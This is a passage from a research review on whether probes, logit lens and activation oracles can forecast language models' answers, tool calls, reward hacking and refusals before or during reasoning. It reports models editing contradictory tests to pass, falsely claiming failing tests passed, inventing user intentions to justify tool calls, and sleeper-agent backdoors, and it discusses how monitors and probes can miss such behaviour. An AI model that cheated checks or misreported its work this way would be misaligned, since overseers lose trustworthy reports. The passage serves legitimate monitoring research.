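On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of R1's reasoning, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began much lower and improved together. To summarise this, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy and averaged the difference between the slopes. For the probe and the monitor, this score was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The score compares how fast accuracy rises, so it is near zero when two curves rise at the same rate, even if one is always higher. For GPT-OSS, the scores were 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so the contrast between easy and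 hard questions is much weaker in that model.

*Reasoning Theater* calls the pattern on MMLU performative reasoning, because the text reads like deliberation even after the answer is available. One example is a question about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gives option B more than 90 percent probability before the reasoning begins, but R1 still writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times.

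A probe can be confident in an answer that the model later changes. On another question, about what a line of code prints in Python 3, the probe becomes 90 percent confident in the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 writes that the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe switch to another option. If the model had stopped when the probe reached 90 percent, it would have given the wrong answer.

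Changes of course in the text do carry some information. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from R1, the probe was at least 90 percent confident from beginning to end. Backtracking, reconsideration and stated realisations appeared about half as often per step in those responses as in the rest. The researchers did not find that shifts in the probe consistently came before or after changes of course in the text.

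### Answers that arrive late

Xu and colleagues covered a wider range of questions, testing two models on 12 tasks. The models were Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning to make its reasoning short and decisive. The clearest result comes from parity, the even-or-odd counting task from an earlier section. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the readout gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 after the model had counted the second-to-last digit and 0.97 after the last. In Qwen3-32B, the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.94.

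The prompt contains every digit, so the information needed to answer was there from the start. The trained model eventually gets 98.3 percent of these questions right, but the readout could not detect the answer early in the model's activations. In a task about whether two points in a network are connected, the answer likewise appeared only after the model had traced a complete path.

On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the readout's accuracy rose sharply within the first few tokens. But on almost all tasks, the early readout was less accurate than the same model answering without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression rather than the result of a plan. However, their readout uses one activation at a time, so it may miss information that an attention probe would collect from several tokens.

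*Why2Speak* (2026) found that probe performance jumped even later in a model that decides whether to act or abstain. A quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.68, about the same as a predictor that used only the text. At the end of the reasoning, their AUROC was 0.976.

A late jump can also occur simply because the model is about to write the answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles in which a model weighs several named candidates. From the same activations, they trained one probe to predict the final answer and another to predict the next candidate the text would mention. In Qwen3.5-4B, just before the text first named a wrong candidate, the next-mention probe was right 96.6 percent of the time and the final-answer probe 22.1 percent,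 compared with 18.6 percent for guessing. The final-answer probe's accuracy rose only as the text came close to naming the answer in its conclusion, from 18 percent sixteen tokens before the name to 39 percent at four tokens and 86 percent at one.

A probe partway through the reasoning may therefore detect the next word rather than a decision. On MMLU, however, the same study found that Qwen3-8B's activations revealed the final answer much more strongly than the next option the text would mention, which supports the claim that answers to such questions exist early. The two experiments used different models, tasks and types of probe, so Han and colleagues could not tell which difference reversed the result.

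### The sentence where the answer locks in

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the exact point at which the answer stops changing. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence p(i) after sentence i. The sentence that raises confidence the most is what they call the commitment boundary:

i* = the sentence i with the largest p(i) − p(i−1)

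The study excluded every case in which the model was already right without reasoning, or in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The data therefore include no correct answers that the model had settled on before reasoning, and the study describes only what happens when reasoning is useful.

Confidence usually rose in one jump. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Chains of thought that passed through confident wrong guesses first were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. After the boundary, the models often questioned and rechecked the answer, but their confidence stayed high.

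To test whether this later text matters, Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition mathematics problems. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers up to the boundary and removed the rest of the reasoning, the model kept its answer in 61 percent of runs. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier text intact, it kept its answer in 95 percent. With 50 percent of the numbers changed, the figures were 27 and 72 percent. The researchers conclude that the text after the boundary has little or no influence on the answer. That holds for the text as the model wrote it, but changing half the numbers after the boundary still changed more than a quarter of the answers.

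### Forecasts of news events

A model cannot recall the answer to a question about a future event, although the prompt may contain strong hints. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied models trained to forecast news, for example to name the court that will hold a hearing. Most prompts included several retrieved news articles. The researchers ran a 32-billion-parameter forecaster ten times per question with its usual reasoning, and ten times with the reasoning left empty so that it had to answer at once.

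The immediate answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67 percent of the main test questions, and on 64 and 56 percent of the questions in two sets from another source. The model's stated confidence was also similar with and without reasoning (rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning led to the correct answer 4 percent of the time and to the same wrong answer 72 percent of the time.

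In the remaining third of questions, some mismatches between the immediate and reasoned answers must come from randomness rather than from reasoning changing the answer. The model can give different forecasts when it reasons about the same question twice. In a related 8-billion-parameter model, the share of runs that gave the most common answer fell from 66 to 30 percent as the sampling temperature rose from 0.2 to 2.

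Sarfati and colleagues then measured how widely the immediate answers spread, using the entropy of the probabilities p that the model gave to its candidate answers:

H = −Σ p ln p

H is zero when one answer has all the probability and 0.69 when two answers share it equally. The questions were divided into thirds by H. In the lowest third, the model was right 54 percent of the time without reasoning and 56 percent with it. Accuracy rose from 35 to 39 percent in the middle third and from 9 to 13 percent in the highest. Each third has only about 100 questions, so each gain amounts to a few questions. A classifier that used H and related signals to decide when to skip the reasoning saved 30 to 47 percent of the generated tokens without a measurable loss of accuracy.

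These results come from the model's outputs when it skips its reasoning, so they don't depend on a probe. They show that the prompt alone usually leads to the same forecast, but not where in the network the forecast is stored.

### Which answer, and whether it will be right

Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes on the 8-billion-parameter forecaster to predict whether its forecast would turn out to be correct. At the end of the prompt, these probes reached an AUROC of about 0.76. Such a probe can succeed without any information about which answer the model will give, because it may only detect that a question is hard or that the articles in the prompt don't mention the answer.

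On yes-or-no questions, predicting whether the model will be right is closely linked to predicting its answer, because anyone who knows the correct answer can work out one from the other. On open questions, knowing that the model will be wrong doesn't determine its answer. For example, a model that fails at a hard integral could write many different wrong results.

Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, used a classifier on a language model's internal activations to predict whether its chain of thought would succeed. The classifier did well even before the model had written any tokens, and it beat a separate language model that read only the generated text. Using activations from later in the reasoning did not always improve the predictions. Cutting the reasoning short gave better answers than skipping it but worse answers than letting it finish, so the rest of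 the reasoning was still useful even though its success could be predicted early.

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, tested this on 1,500 mathematics problems, half easy and half hard. After Qwen3-8B had written four reasoning tokens, a linear probe predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84. A baseline that combined uncertainty about the next token with the length of the text so far reached at most 0.59.

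Problem difficulty explains much of the probe's AUROC of 0.84. The model solved 85.1 percent of the easy problems and 32.1 percent of the hard ones, so about 73 percent of its right answers were on easy problems and 82 percent of its wrong answers were on hard ones. A predictor based only on whether a problem came from the easy or the hard half would therefore have an AUROC of (0.73 + 0.82) / 2, or about 0.77. The probe's AUROC was 0.77 on the easy problems alone and 0.72 on the hard ones alone, which is a fairer measure of what it adds beyond difficulty.

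David stopped every solution at 512 tokens. When Xu and colleagues gave the same model problems from the same source in multiple-choice form, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, it got 98.3 percent right. Many of the failures that David's probe predicted were therefore probably solutions that reached the token limit, and the probe may partly have been predicting solution length. None of this shows whether a probe for correctness would transfer to other subjects.

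### When an answer is fixed early

A single pass through the network produces the activations at the end of the prompt, so they can contain the answer only if one pass is enough to find it. Each token of reasoning gives the model another pass. This explains most of the differences between tasks. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B answered 78.8 percent of Xu and colleagues' MMLU questions correctly but only 46.8 percent of the parity questions, where guessing would get 50 percent.

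A model can usually recall a fact in one pass, and sometimes it can combine facts in one pass too. *MicroLens* (2026) gives an example in which Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, reasons step by step to a question whose answer is "Canberra". At the question mark, the logit lens ranks "Canberra" first from layer 27 of 34 onward, long before the model writes "Australia" in its reasoning. This is a single example, but the logit lens does not require a trained probe.

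Xu and colleagues used their readout to decide when a model could skip its reasoning. If the readout was confident within the first five reasoning tokens, the model stopped reasoning and answered. With a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped the reasoning on 16.2 percent of CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4 percent of MMLU, 1.2 percent of GPQA and none of the parity questions. Average accuracy across the tasks fell by 0.03 points. The readout was thus confident more often on easy questions than on hard ones, but the model still skipped the reasoning on only a small share of the easy ones.

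Larger models can do more in one pass, and their answers tend to be readable earlier. *Reasoning Theater* compared R1 with four smaller models. Averaged over all positions in the reasoning, the best probe's accuracy on MMLU was 55 percent for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64 percent for 7 billion, 72 percent for 14 billion, 73 percent for 32 billion and 88 percent for R1. Size may not be the only cause, because the smaller models learned to reason by imitating R1.

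A model's family can matter more than a question's difficulty in how early the model settles on an answer. In Scalena and colleagues' data, Gemma 4 26B often reached its final answer after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning, while GPT-OSS 20B often took 43 to 68 percent on the same four sets of problems. *Reasoning Theater* found that difficulty made a large difference, but it included questions that the models could answer without any reasoning. Scalena and colleagues removed the questions that a model got right without reasoning, which probably excluded most of the easy ones.

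## Can a model's next action be read before it reasons?

Many language models now run as agents, acting through tools such as a weather service, a calendar or a payment system. The model calls a tool by writing its name and inputs in a fixed format, and a program runs the tool and returns the result. A wrong call can send a message or issue a refund, so predicting calls before the model makes them would help anyone supervising the agent.

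### To call a tool or not

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested whether probes can predict a tool call before the model starts reasoning. They used two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks, When2Call and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Each prompt contains a request and a list of tools. The model either calls a tool or replies in words, for example to explain that no tool fits.

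In all four combinations of model and benchmark, a linear probe on the activation just before the first reasoning token had an AUROC above 0.9. About 5 percent of the way into the reasoning, scores dropped, then recovered. The early probe and the probe at the end of the reasoning made the same prediction more than 80 percent of the time. In a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, the early probes also did well but agreed less often with the late ones, which fits the earlier finding that this model tends to settle on answers late.

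The researchers then steered the two main models towards or away from calling a tool. The table shows how many decisions flipped out of 100 held-out prompts in each case.

| Model | Benchmark | Steered away from a call | Steered towards a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 45 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58 | 79 |

Steering along an unrelated direction flipped no decisions. The steering strength was 12 everywhere except for GLM on BFCL, where it was 30, so the high figures in the last row are partly due to stronger steering.

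When steering stopped a model from making a tool call, the model's reasoning was also longer on average in all four settings. In one case, Qwen had found a hair salon search that matched the request exactly. Under steering, it questioned whether "Pleasanton" needed a state after it, wrote nearly three times as much, and asked the user for more details.

Models steered towards a tool call often invented a justification for it. Asked about playing "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen wrote that the tool adjusts volume, then concluded that the user must want that anyway and set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared steered and unsteered transcripts and categorized the differences. On When2Call, they agreed on the category for 58 of the cases where steering flipped Qwen towards a call. In 53 of those, they found that Qwen had made up facts or user intentions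 to support the call.

In other cases, steering changed the model's reasoning but not its decision. When asked for the weather in the Mexican state of Quintana Roo, a steered model wrote 3.6 times as much reasoning, much of it about whether the tool accepts states, but made the same call as it had without steering. In another case, the model briefly proposed a weather function that was not on its list, then returned to its original conclusion that no tool fitted.

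Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest penalising a model during reinforcement learning when a linear probe can confidently predict its action early, so that the written reasoning has more influence on the action. That penalty would also reward a model whose early choice is just harder for the probe to detect.

### A decision, or a match between request and tools?

The main objection to this result is that the action is often predictable from the prompt alone. If a user wants an application's version number and the listed tools only manage access permissions, anyone who reads the prompt can guess that the model will not call a tool. The probe may be detecting whether the request matches a tool, rather than a decision. Agreement between early and late probes doesn't rule this out, because both could detect the same match even if the model chose its action in between.

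Researchers could help settle this by testing whether a classifier that reads only the prompt's text predicts the same actions. They could also score the probe only on prompts where the model acts against the benchmark's label, such as by calling an unsuitable tool, because a match detector and a decision detector would give different predictions there. Finally, they could patch the activation at the last prompt token to see whether the action changes accordingly. Esakkiraja and colleagues rely on probe scores, agreement between positions, steering and comparisons of transcripts, none of which separates the two explanations.

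Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, compared activations with text for predicting *which* tool a model will call. They averaged the activations at the last prompt token over two or three example requests per tool, then matched each new request to the nearest average. A sentence encoder, a separate model given only the text of the request, did about as well. On a benchmark of ten similar tools, the encoder was right 75 percent of the time, and matching on activations was right between 43 and 77 percent of the time, depending on the language model.

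Topic is only part of the explanation, however. In a simulated airline help desk where every tool concerns the same subject, a linear probe still predicted the next call better than one trained on shuffled labels. Across eight models, steering activations from one tool's average towards another's produced the target tool in 56 to 78 percent of 210 test pairs, compared with at most 1 percent without steering. Steering never worked between near-synonyms such as "send_email" and "send_message".

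These prompts already contained the opening of the tool call, so the model wrote the tool's name next. At the last layer, steering could work merely by making a tool's name more likely. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues compared their steering direction with one built only from the output weights for the tool names. In three models they examined closely, their own direction switched more calls at middle layers.

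They also took the difference between a model's activations on two requests and patched in only the part along the steering direction. At the layers where patching the whole difference had a clear effect, patching this part produced 30 to 84 percent of that effect. This is better evidence than steering alone that the model relies on the direction. But it shows only that the choice is present when the model is about to write the name, not that it is present before a long chain of thought.

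*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* reports that steering activations along a direction could raise or lower tool use in five open models, even though the activations at actual tool calls did not align consistently with that direction.

### When the activations and the action disagree

A probe can also detect information that is relevant to a model's next action but that the model fails to act on. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, asked six models to solve tasks without tools and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. The tasks included multiplication with small or very large numbers, and questions about real capitals or invented places. A linear probe on the last prompt token's activations predicted this label with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96. The AUROC was still between 0.83 and 0.96 among tasks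 of the same difficulty level, so the probe did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones, though it may have partly recognised the type of task.

When free to use tools, the models called them far too often. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. A probe for whether the model *needs* a tool would therefore poorly predict whether it *calls* one. Sun and colleagues used this mismatch to improve the agents. When the probe detected no need for a tool, they started the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool" and let it continue. This reduced calls by 38 percent and accuracy by 1.7 percent.

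*Why2Speak* gives the clearest counterexample to an early decision. The model, Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and must choose whether to speak or stay silent. Probes predicted this choice well only at the end of the reasoning. Before the reasoning, a probe's AUROC was 0.664, against 0.631 for the text alone, with overlapping margins of error. Without reasoning, the same model spoke at 98.9 percent of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2 percent with reasoning, so the reasoning clearly affects the action here.

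The researchers also fine-tuned a version to choose immediately, with no reasoning. The probe's AUROC at the same position rose to 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text alone, which is unsurprising because the choice is the next token. The comparison still shows that activations at this position can encode a decision the text doesn't reveal, and that they mostly don't encode one in the reasoning model.

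These results suggest that tool calls can be forecast early partly because the benchmarks make the right action easy to recognise. When the text gives few clues about what the model will do, as in the conversation task, the decision appears to form during the reasoning.

### Forecasting rare harmful acts

Early work on predicting harmful actions used models that researchers had deliberately corrupted. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. Difference-of-means probes detected them with an AUROC above 0.99, according to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026). A planted trigger makes prediction easy because training ties the misbehaviour to one feature of the prompt, so a probe that detects this feature also predicts the misbehaviour. The 2026 paper adds that such work assumes a deceptive model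 represents the difference between its real and stated goals. A probe might find nothing in a model whose real and stated goals match.

More recent work studies misbehaviour that researchers did not deliberately build into the model. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a task marked as solved by cheating. They gave Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks whose tests contradict each other, so no honest solution can pass, and counted it as cheating when the model edited the tests. They built their probe without any examples of cheating. Instead, they had the model write stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, and took the difference between its mean activations for stories in which the task went badly and stories in which it went well.

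During the ten turns before a cheat, the score on this "task badness" direction rose from 3.8 to 6.1 percent of the activation's length. In runs without cheating, it rose by 0.2 points over the matching turns. The size of the rise separated 48 cheating runs from 48 others with an AUROC of 0.77. No fixed threshold would work, because 73 percent of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level at which others cheated.

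This result is weaker than a live forecast. The researchers aligned the runs afterwards, at the turn where the cheating happened or, for runs without cheating, at the typical turn. A monitor would not have that information in advance. The result also depends on the model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the score was high both in runs that cheated and in runs that failed honestly, so it indicated trouble with the task rather than a coming cheat.

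Subtracting the direction from Qwen's activations lowered its cheating rate on one task from 97 to 39 percent, while subtracting a random direction made no difference. But the effective doses were about ten times the natural rise in the score, so natural changes in the score probably explain only part of the cheating. Doubling the dose eliminated the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed, which the cheating rate does not capture.

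*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) also finds that activations often reveal reward hacking while the text still looks harmless, but it reads them during the reply. He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, tried to forecast harmful behaviour from the prompt alone. They trained a network to take Qwen3.5-9B's activations on a prompt and predict the model's average activation over its answer. They then took probes trained on real answers and applied them to the predicted activations.

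The test used WeirdChat, a collection of prompts that elicit unexpected behaviour, including deception and encouragement of self-harm. It measured how well each method found the bad answers without raising many false alarms. In all four groups of behaviour, the predicted activations did better than a classifier applied directly to the prompt's activations, though some gains were small.

A second experiment in the same study suggests that much of this forecast comes from the prompt. He and Jiralerspong predicted Qwen3.5's answer activations from those of an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, reading the same prompts. The older model's activations explained 81 percent of the variation between prompts, compared with 86 percent for Qwen3.5's own. Qwen2.5's activations cannot contain Qwen3.5's decision, although similar models may make similar decisions. The researchers did not repeat the test for the harmful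 behaviours themselves, where Qwen3.5's own activations might matter more.

Reading the reasoning as well as the prompt gives a stronger signal. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) predicted whether seven reasoning models would end with a harmful response. Probes on the last token alone averaged an AUROC of 0.72, while probes that took each feature's maximum across all tokens averaged 0.925. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) also uses multiple tokens, averaging activations over the last 32 before each of an agent's steps.

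Probes trained to recognise harmful content in a fixed template did nearly as well as probes trained on the models' own behaviour (0.96 against 0.97 for Qwen3-14B, for example). The probes may therefore mostly detect harmful content in the prompt and reasoning. They are most useful when harmless-looking reasoning leads to a harmful response, and they caught roughly 40 percent of those cases at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

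### Turning activations into words

A probe answers only the question it was trained on. Newer tools describe an activation in ordinary language, so in principle they could reveal an action that nobody thought to look for. The natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on the "rabbit" couplet is one example. If V(h) is the description of an activation h, and R(V(h)) is the activation rebuilt from it, training makes the average of this error small:

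error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

This formula does not favour information about the future. The networks also begin their training on summaries of the text that came before each activation, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes. A coming action will appear in the description only if the activation contains it and mentioning it helps to rebuild the activation. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that further training does not make the false details in these descriptions less common.

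An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers insert the activations into the oracle's prompt at placeholder tokens, next to a question in plain English, so a user could ask whether the model is about to call a tool. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes training some oracles to predict the text before or after the point where an activation was recorded. Its tests cover such things as a secret word that the model avoids, the instructions the model received and the oracle's tendency to invent details, but none covers the model's upcoming actions.

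*AuditBench* (2026) gives an auditing agent an oracle's descriptions of activations on 50 prompts, to help it find behaviours that researchers have hidden in a model. This concerns the model's general tendencies rather than its next action. The closest test of forecasting so far appears to be the rhyme experiment, where the description named a word that the model often went on to write. A simple, direct test would be to ask an oracle, just before the reasoning starts, whether the model will call a tool, and compare its answers with those of a linear probe and of a model that reads only the prompt.

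## Can refusal be forecast from the prompt's activations?

Refusal is a convenient behaviour to forecast because chat models refuse often, most replies either help or decline, and stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" make refusals easy to label. Researchers also had a text-only forecast to compare against before most of the probing work began.

ChatGPT's activations are not public, so Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tried to predict its refusals from the prompt's text. They labelled its replies to 1,706 prompts by hand and trained a classifier that recognised refusals with 96 percent accuracy. They used it to label ChatGPT's replies to 10,000 Quora questions, many of them posted to provoke rather than to get an answer. They then trained a second classifier to predict refusals from the questions alone. It was 76 percent accurate on 985 questions with hand-labelled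 replies.

Always predicting compliance would have done nearly as well, with an accuracy of about 69 percent. The sample had about 400 sincere questions and 600 insincere ones, and ChatGPT complied with 93 percent of the sincere questions and 53 percent of the insincere ones.

Refusal is also not strictly binary, and Reuter and Schulze counted several kinds of reply as refusals. Among the hand-labelled replies, 346 rejected the request outright, 215 answered a related but more acceptable question, 61 disputed a premise and 21 gave an answer while disowning it. Outright rejections were therefore only a little over half of the total.

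### Harmfulness and refusal are different signals

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found one direction in the activations that largely separates refused from accepted requests. Changing the activations along this direction changes whether the models refuse, so the models use this information.

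Researchers usually compute such a direction as the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. A well-behaved model refuses nearly all the harmful requests and accepts nearly all the harmless ones, so the direction could represent either the request's harmfulness or the coming refusal.

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at cases where Llama and Qwen models refused harmless requests or accepted harmful ones. In a chat prompt, the user's instruction is followed by a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt. At each position, they computed one cluster for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that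 it accepted. Then they checked which cluster the mistakes were closer to.

| Mistake | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless request, refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations therefore tended to group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by the model's behaviour at the end of the prompt. A forecaster that reads the earlier position would do worst on harmful requests the model accepts and harmless ones it refuses, which are the requests where a forecast is most useful.

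Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects. They added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They interpret the second result as a sign that the model's judgement of harm had not changed. But "No" is a typical refusal word, so a direction that merely promotes refusal words would also have kept the answer at "No". In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, they agreed that the refusal direction may work by eliciting refusal words directly.

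The harmfulness reading can also reflect an instruction's last token rather than its harmfulness. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) built a harm direction at the last instruction token in the same way, and in 71 of 75 training runs that token explained the direction's scores. Of the harmful instructions used to build the direction, 84 percent ended in a word, compared with 19 percent of the harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues used other data, so their result may not have this flaw. *HARC* (2026) found that the separation between harmfulness and refusal also varies by model family. The two were most clearly separate on the prompt side in Llama and Gemma models and more entangled in Mistral and Qwen.

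A different way to separate refusal from harm is to keep the request the same and change only how the user asks. Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, put a first-person emotional statement in front of requests without changing the task or its risk. They measured the activation's position along a refusal direction at the last prompt token and compared the scores s(w) of typical refusal and compliance words as the first token of the reply:

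M = ln Σ exp(s(w)) over refusal words − ln Σ exp(s(w)) over compliance words

In two 8-billion-parameter models, emotional wording moved harmless requests towards refusal on both measures, and the models refused them more often. In Llama 3.1, M rose by 0.73 on average, which roughly doubles the odds of a refusal word over a compliance word, but actual refusals of harmless requests rose only from 17.2 to 21.4 percent. The refusal reading thus follows behaviour even when the risk stays the same, but a large shift in it may change few replies.

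### Declining for lack of knowledge

Models also decline when they don't know an answer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared activations with text as predictors of these refusals. Kazei asked three small open models 784 factual questions, most of them about events after the models' training data ended. For the questions a model didn't answer correctly, Kazei trained a probe on activations at the last prompt token to predict whether the model would decline or make something up. Kazei compared the probe with four text-only classifiers that used features such as the question's words, its length, its subject and any year it mentioned.

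The probe beat the best text-only classifier by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and by 16.3 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Its 2.2-point margin on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 was within the noise. Llama declined 97.5 percent of the later-event questions that it didn't get right, which left little variation to predict.

In Qwen, the probe did best at the last layer. When Kazei converted the probe's direction into token scores, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", because Qwen's refusals nearly always open with "As of my knowledge cutoff". The probe was therefore mostly detecting the next word. In Gemma, the probe did best at layer 19 of 26, before the network had finished computing the next word.

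*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the two kinds of refusal share a signal. It used 213 sets of four matched prompts. A set might include a request for an invented person's phone number, which no model can know, a request for a real person's number, which would violate privacy, and an acceptable version of each. At the last prompt token, the shift in activations from acceptable to refused prompts pointed in similar directions for both kinds, with a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the best layer (1 would mean the same direction).

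Probes trained on safety refusals were 80 to 86 percent accurate on knowledge refusals, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58 to 63 percent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would be 50 percent accurate. Son and colleagues kept only sets on which all six of their models behaved as intended, so the data included no harmful requests that a model answered. The results therefore don't show whether the probes detect the refusal or the reason for it.

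### What the first token reveals

If refusals begin with stock phrases, they should be detectable from the probabilities of the first token. Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, tested this on about 3,000 chats, which they sorted into refusals, thanks, greetings and ordinary conversation. They ran each model for a single step, recorded the first-token probabilities and assigned each chat the most common category among the three chats with the most similar probabilities. Accuracy was 99.4 to 99.8 percent on five open models and 97 to 98 percent on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for which only the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens are available.

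This is also a forecast from the prompt's activations, which determine these probabilities, but it covers only the next token. The high accuracy is weak evidence about refusal because Kainan and Zychlinski labelled the "refusal" chats by their source, an existing collection of harmful requests, without checking whether each model refused. They also gave the reasoning models an empty block in place of their reasoning, which removed the long gap that would make the forecast difficult.

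Two details suggest that the probabilities do track the reply. Some ordinary requests referred to missing text, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence below. These landed near the refusals, because the models could only explain that they were unable to help. A harmless request for a Black Forest cake recipe also moved towards the refusals when the operator's instructions prohibited that recipe.

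The first token doesn't determine the rest of the reply, though. Kazei took 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly and steered its activation at the last prompt token towards refusal. With the strongest steering, every reply opened with a refusal phrase, but only 30 percent declined to answer. The others typically began with a phrase like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer.

### Forecasting refusal while a model reasons

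A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its reply, so its first token is much less useful for predicting whether it will refuse. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested forecasts on such models using only harmful requests, so their probe couldn't succeed by telling harmful requests from harmless ones. They cut off the reasoning after each sentence, had the model reply from there, and used each benchmark's automatic evaluator to label the reply safe or unsafe. A linear probe then predicted the label from the activation at the end of the last sentence before the cut.

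They scored the forecasts with F1, which combines precision P, the share of replies predicted safe that are safe, with recall R, the share of safe replies that the forecast finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The probe scored 69 to 74 on three benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 52 to 65 for the best text-reading method on each and 24 to 33 for random guessing. In a smaller test on 60 examples, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students. The students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant features such as the length of the reasoning.

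The probe's advantage depends partly on the measure. Chan and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds. By this measure, the probe clearly beat the text classifiers in two of the five models tested on the StrongReject benchmark and roughly tied with them in two others. In the fifth, the probe scored 54 and one of the text classifiers scored 61.

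The probe's F1 rose steadily as it received more of the reasoning, from about 50 with none of it to between 75 and 80 with all of it. The prompt's activations therefore contain some information about whether the model will refuse, but much of the signal appears during the reasoning. Chan and colleagues estimate that a monitor needs about half of the reasoning to make reliable forecasts.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning. The probe had an F1 of about 80 on all three benchmarks, compared with 62 to 69 for two language models that read the reasoning. These scores are misleading because 69 to 78 percent of this model's replies were safe, so always predicting "safe" would give an F1 of 82 to 88, higher than the probe's.

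Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure here because it averages the accuracy on safe replies and the accuracy on unsafe ones, so always guessing the same class scores 50 percent.

| Benchmark | Probe | Better text monitor | Probe after extra training | Better text monitor after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 71.4% | 63.8% | 80.2% | 74.6% |
| StrongReject | 74.1% | 68.1% | 77.1% | 73.4% |
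| SORRY-Bench | 68.5% | 64.5% | 73.6% | 69.8% |

The extra training rewarded the model for writing reasoning that carries more information about its reply than the prompt alone does. It made both kinds of forecast more accurate and slightly reduced the probe's lead. It also changed how often the model gave unsafe replies on two of the benchmarks, so the forecasts before and after training were of slightly different behavior.

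A forecast of refusal made partway through a model's reasoning can also be wrong. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to tell refusals from normal answers and tracked its score through the reasoning. In reasoning models that often comply with harmful requests, the score rose and levelled off at a value that predicted refusal, about as high as in well-behaved models. It then fell sharply at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning, while well-behaved models showed little or no drop.

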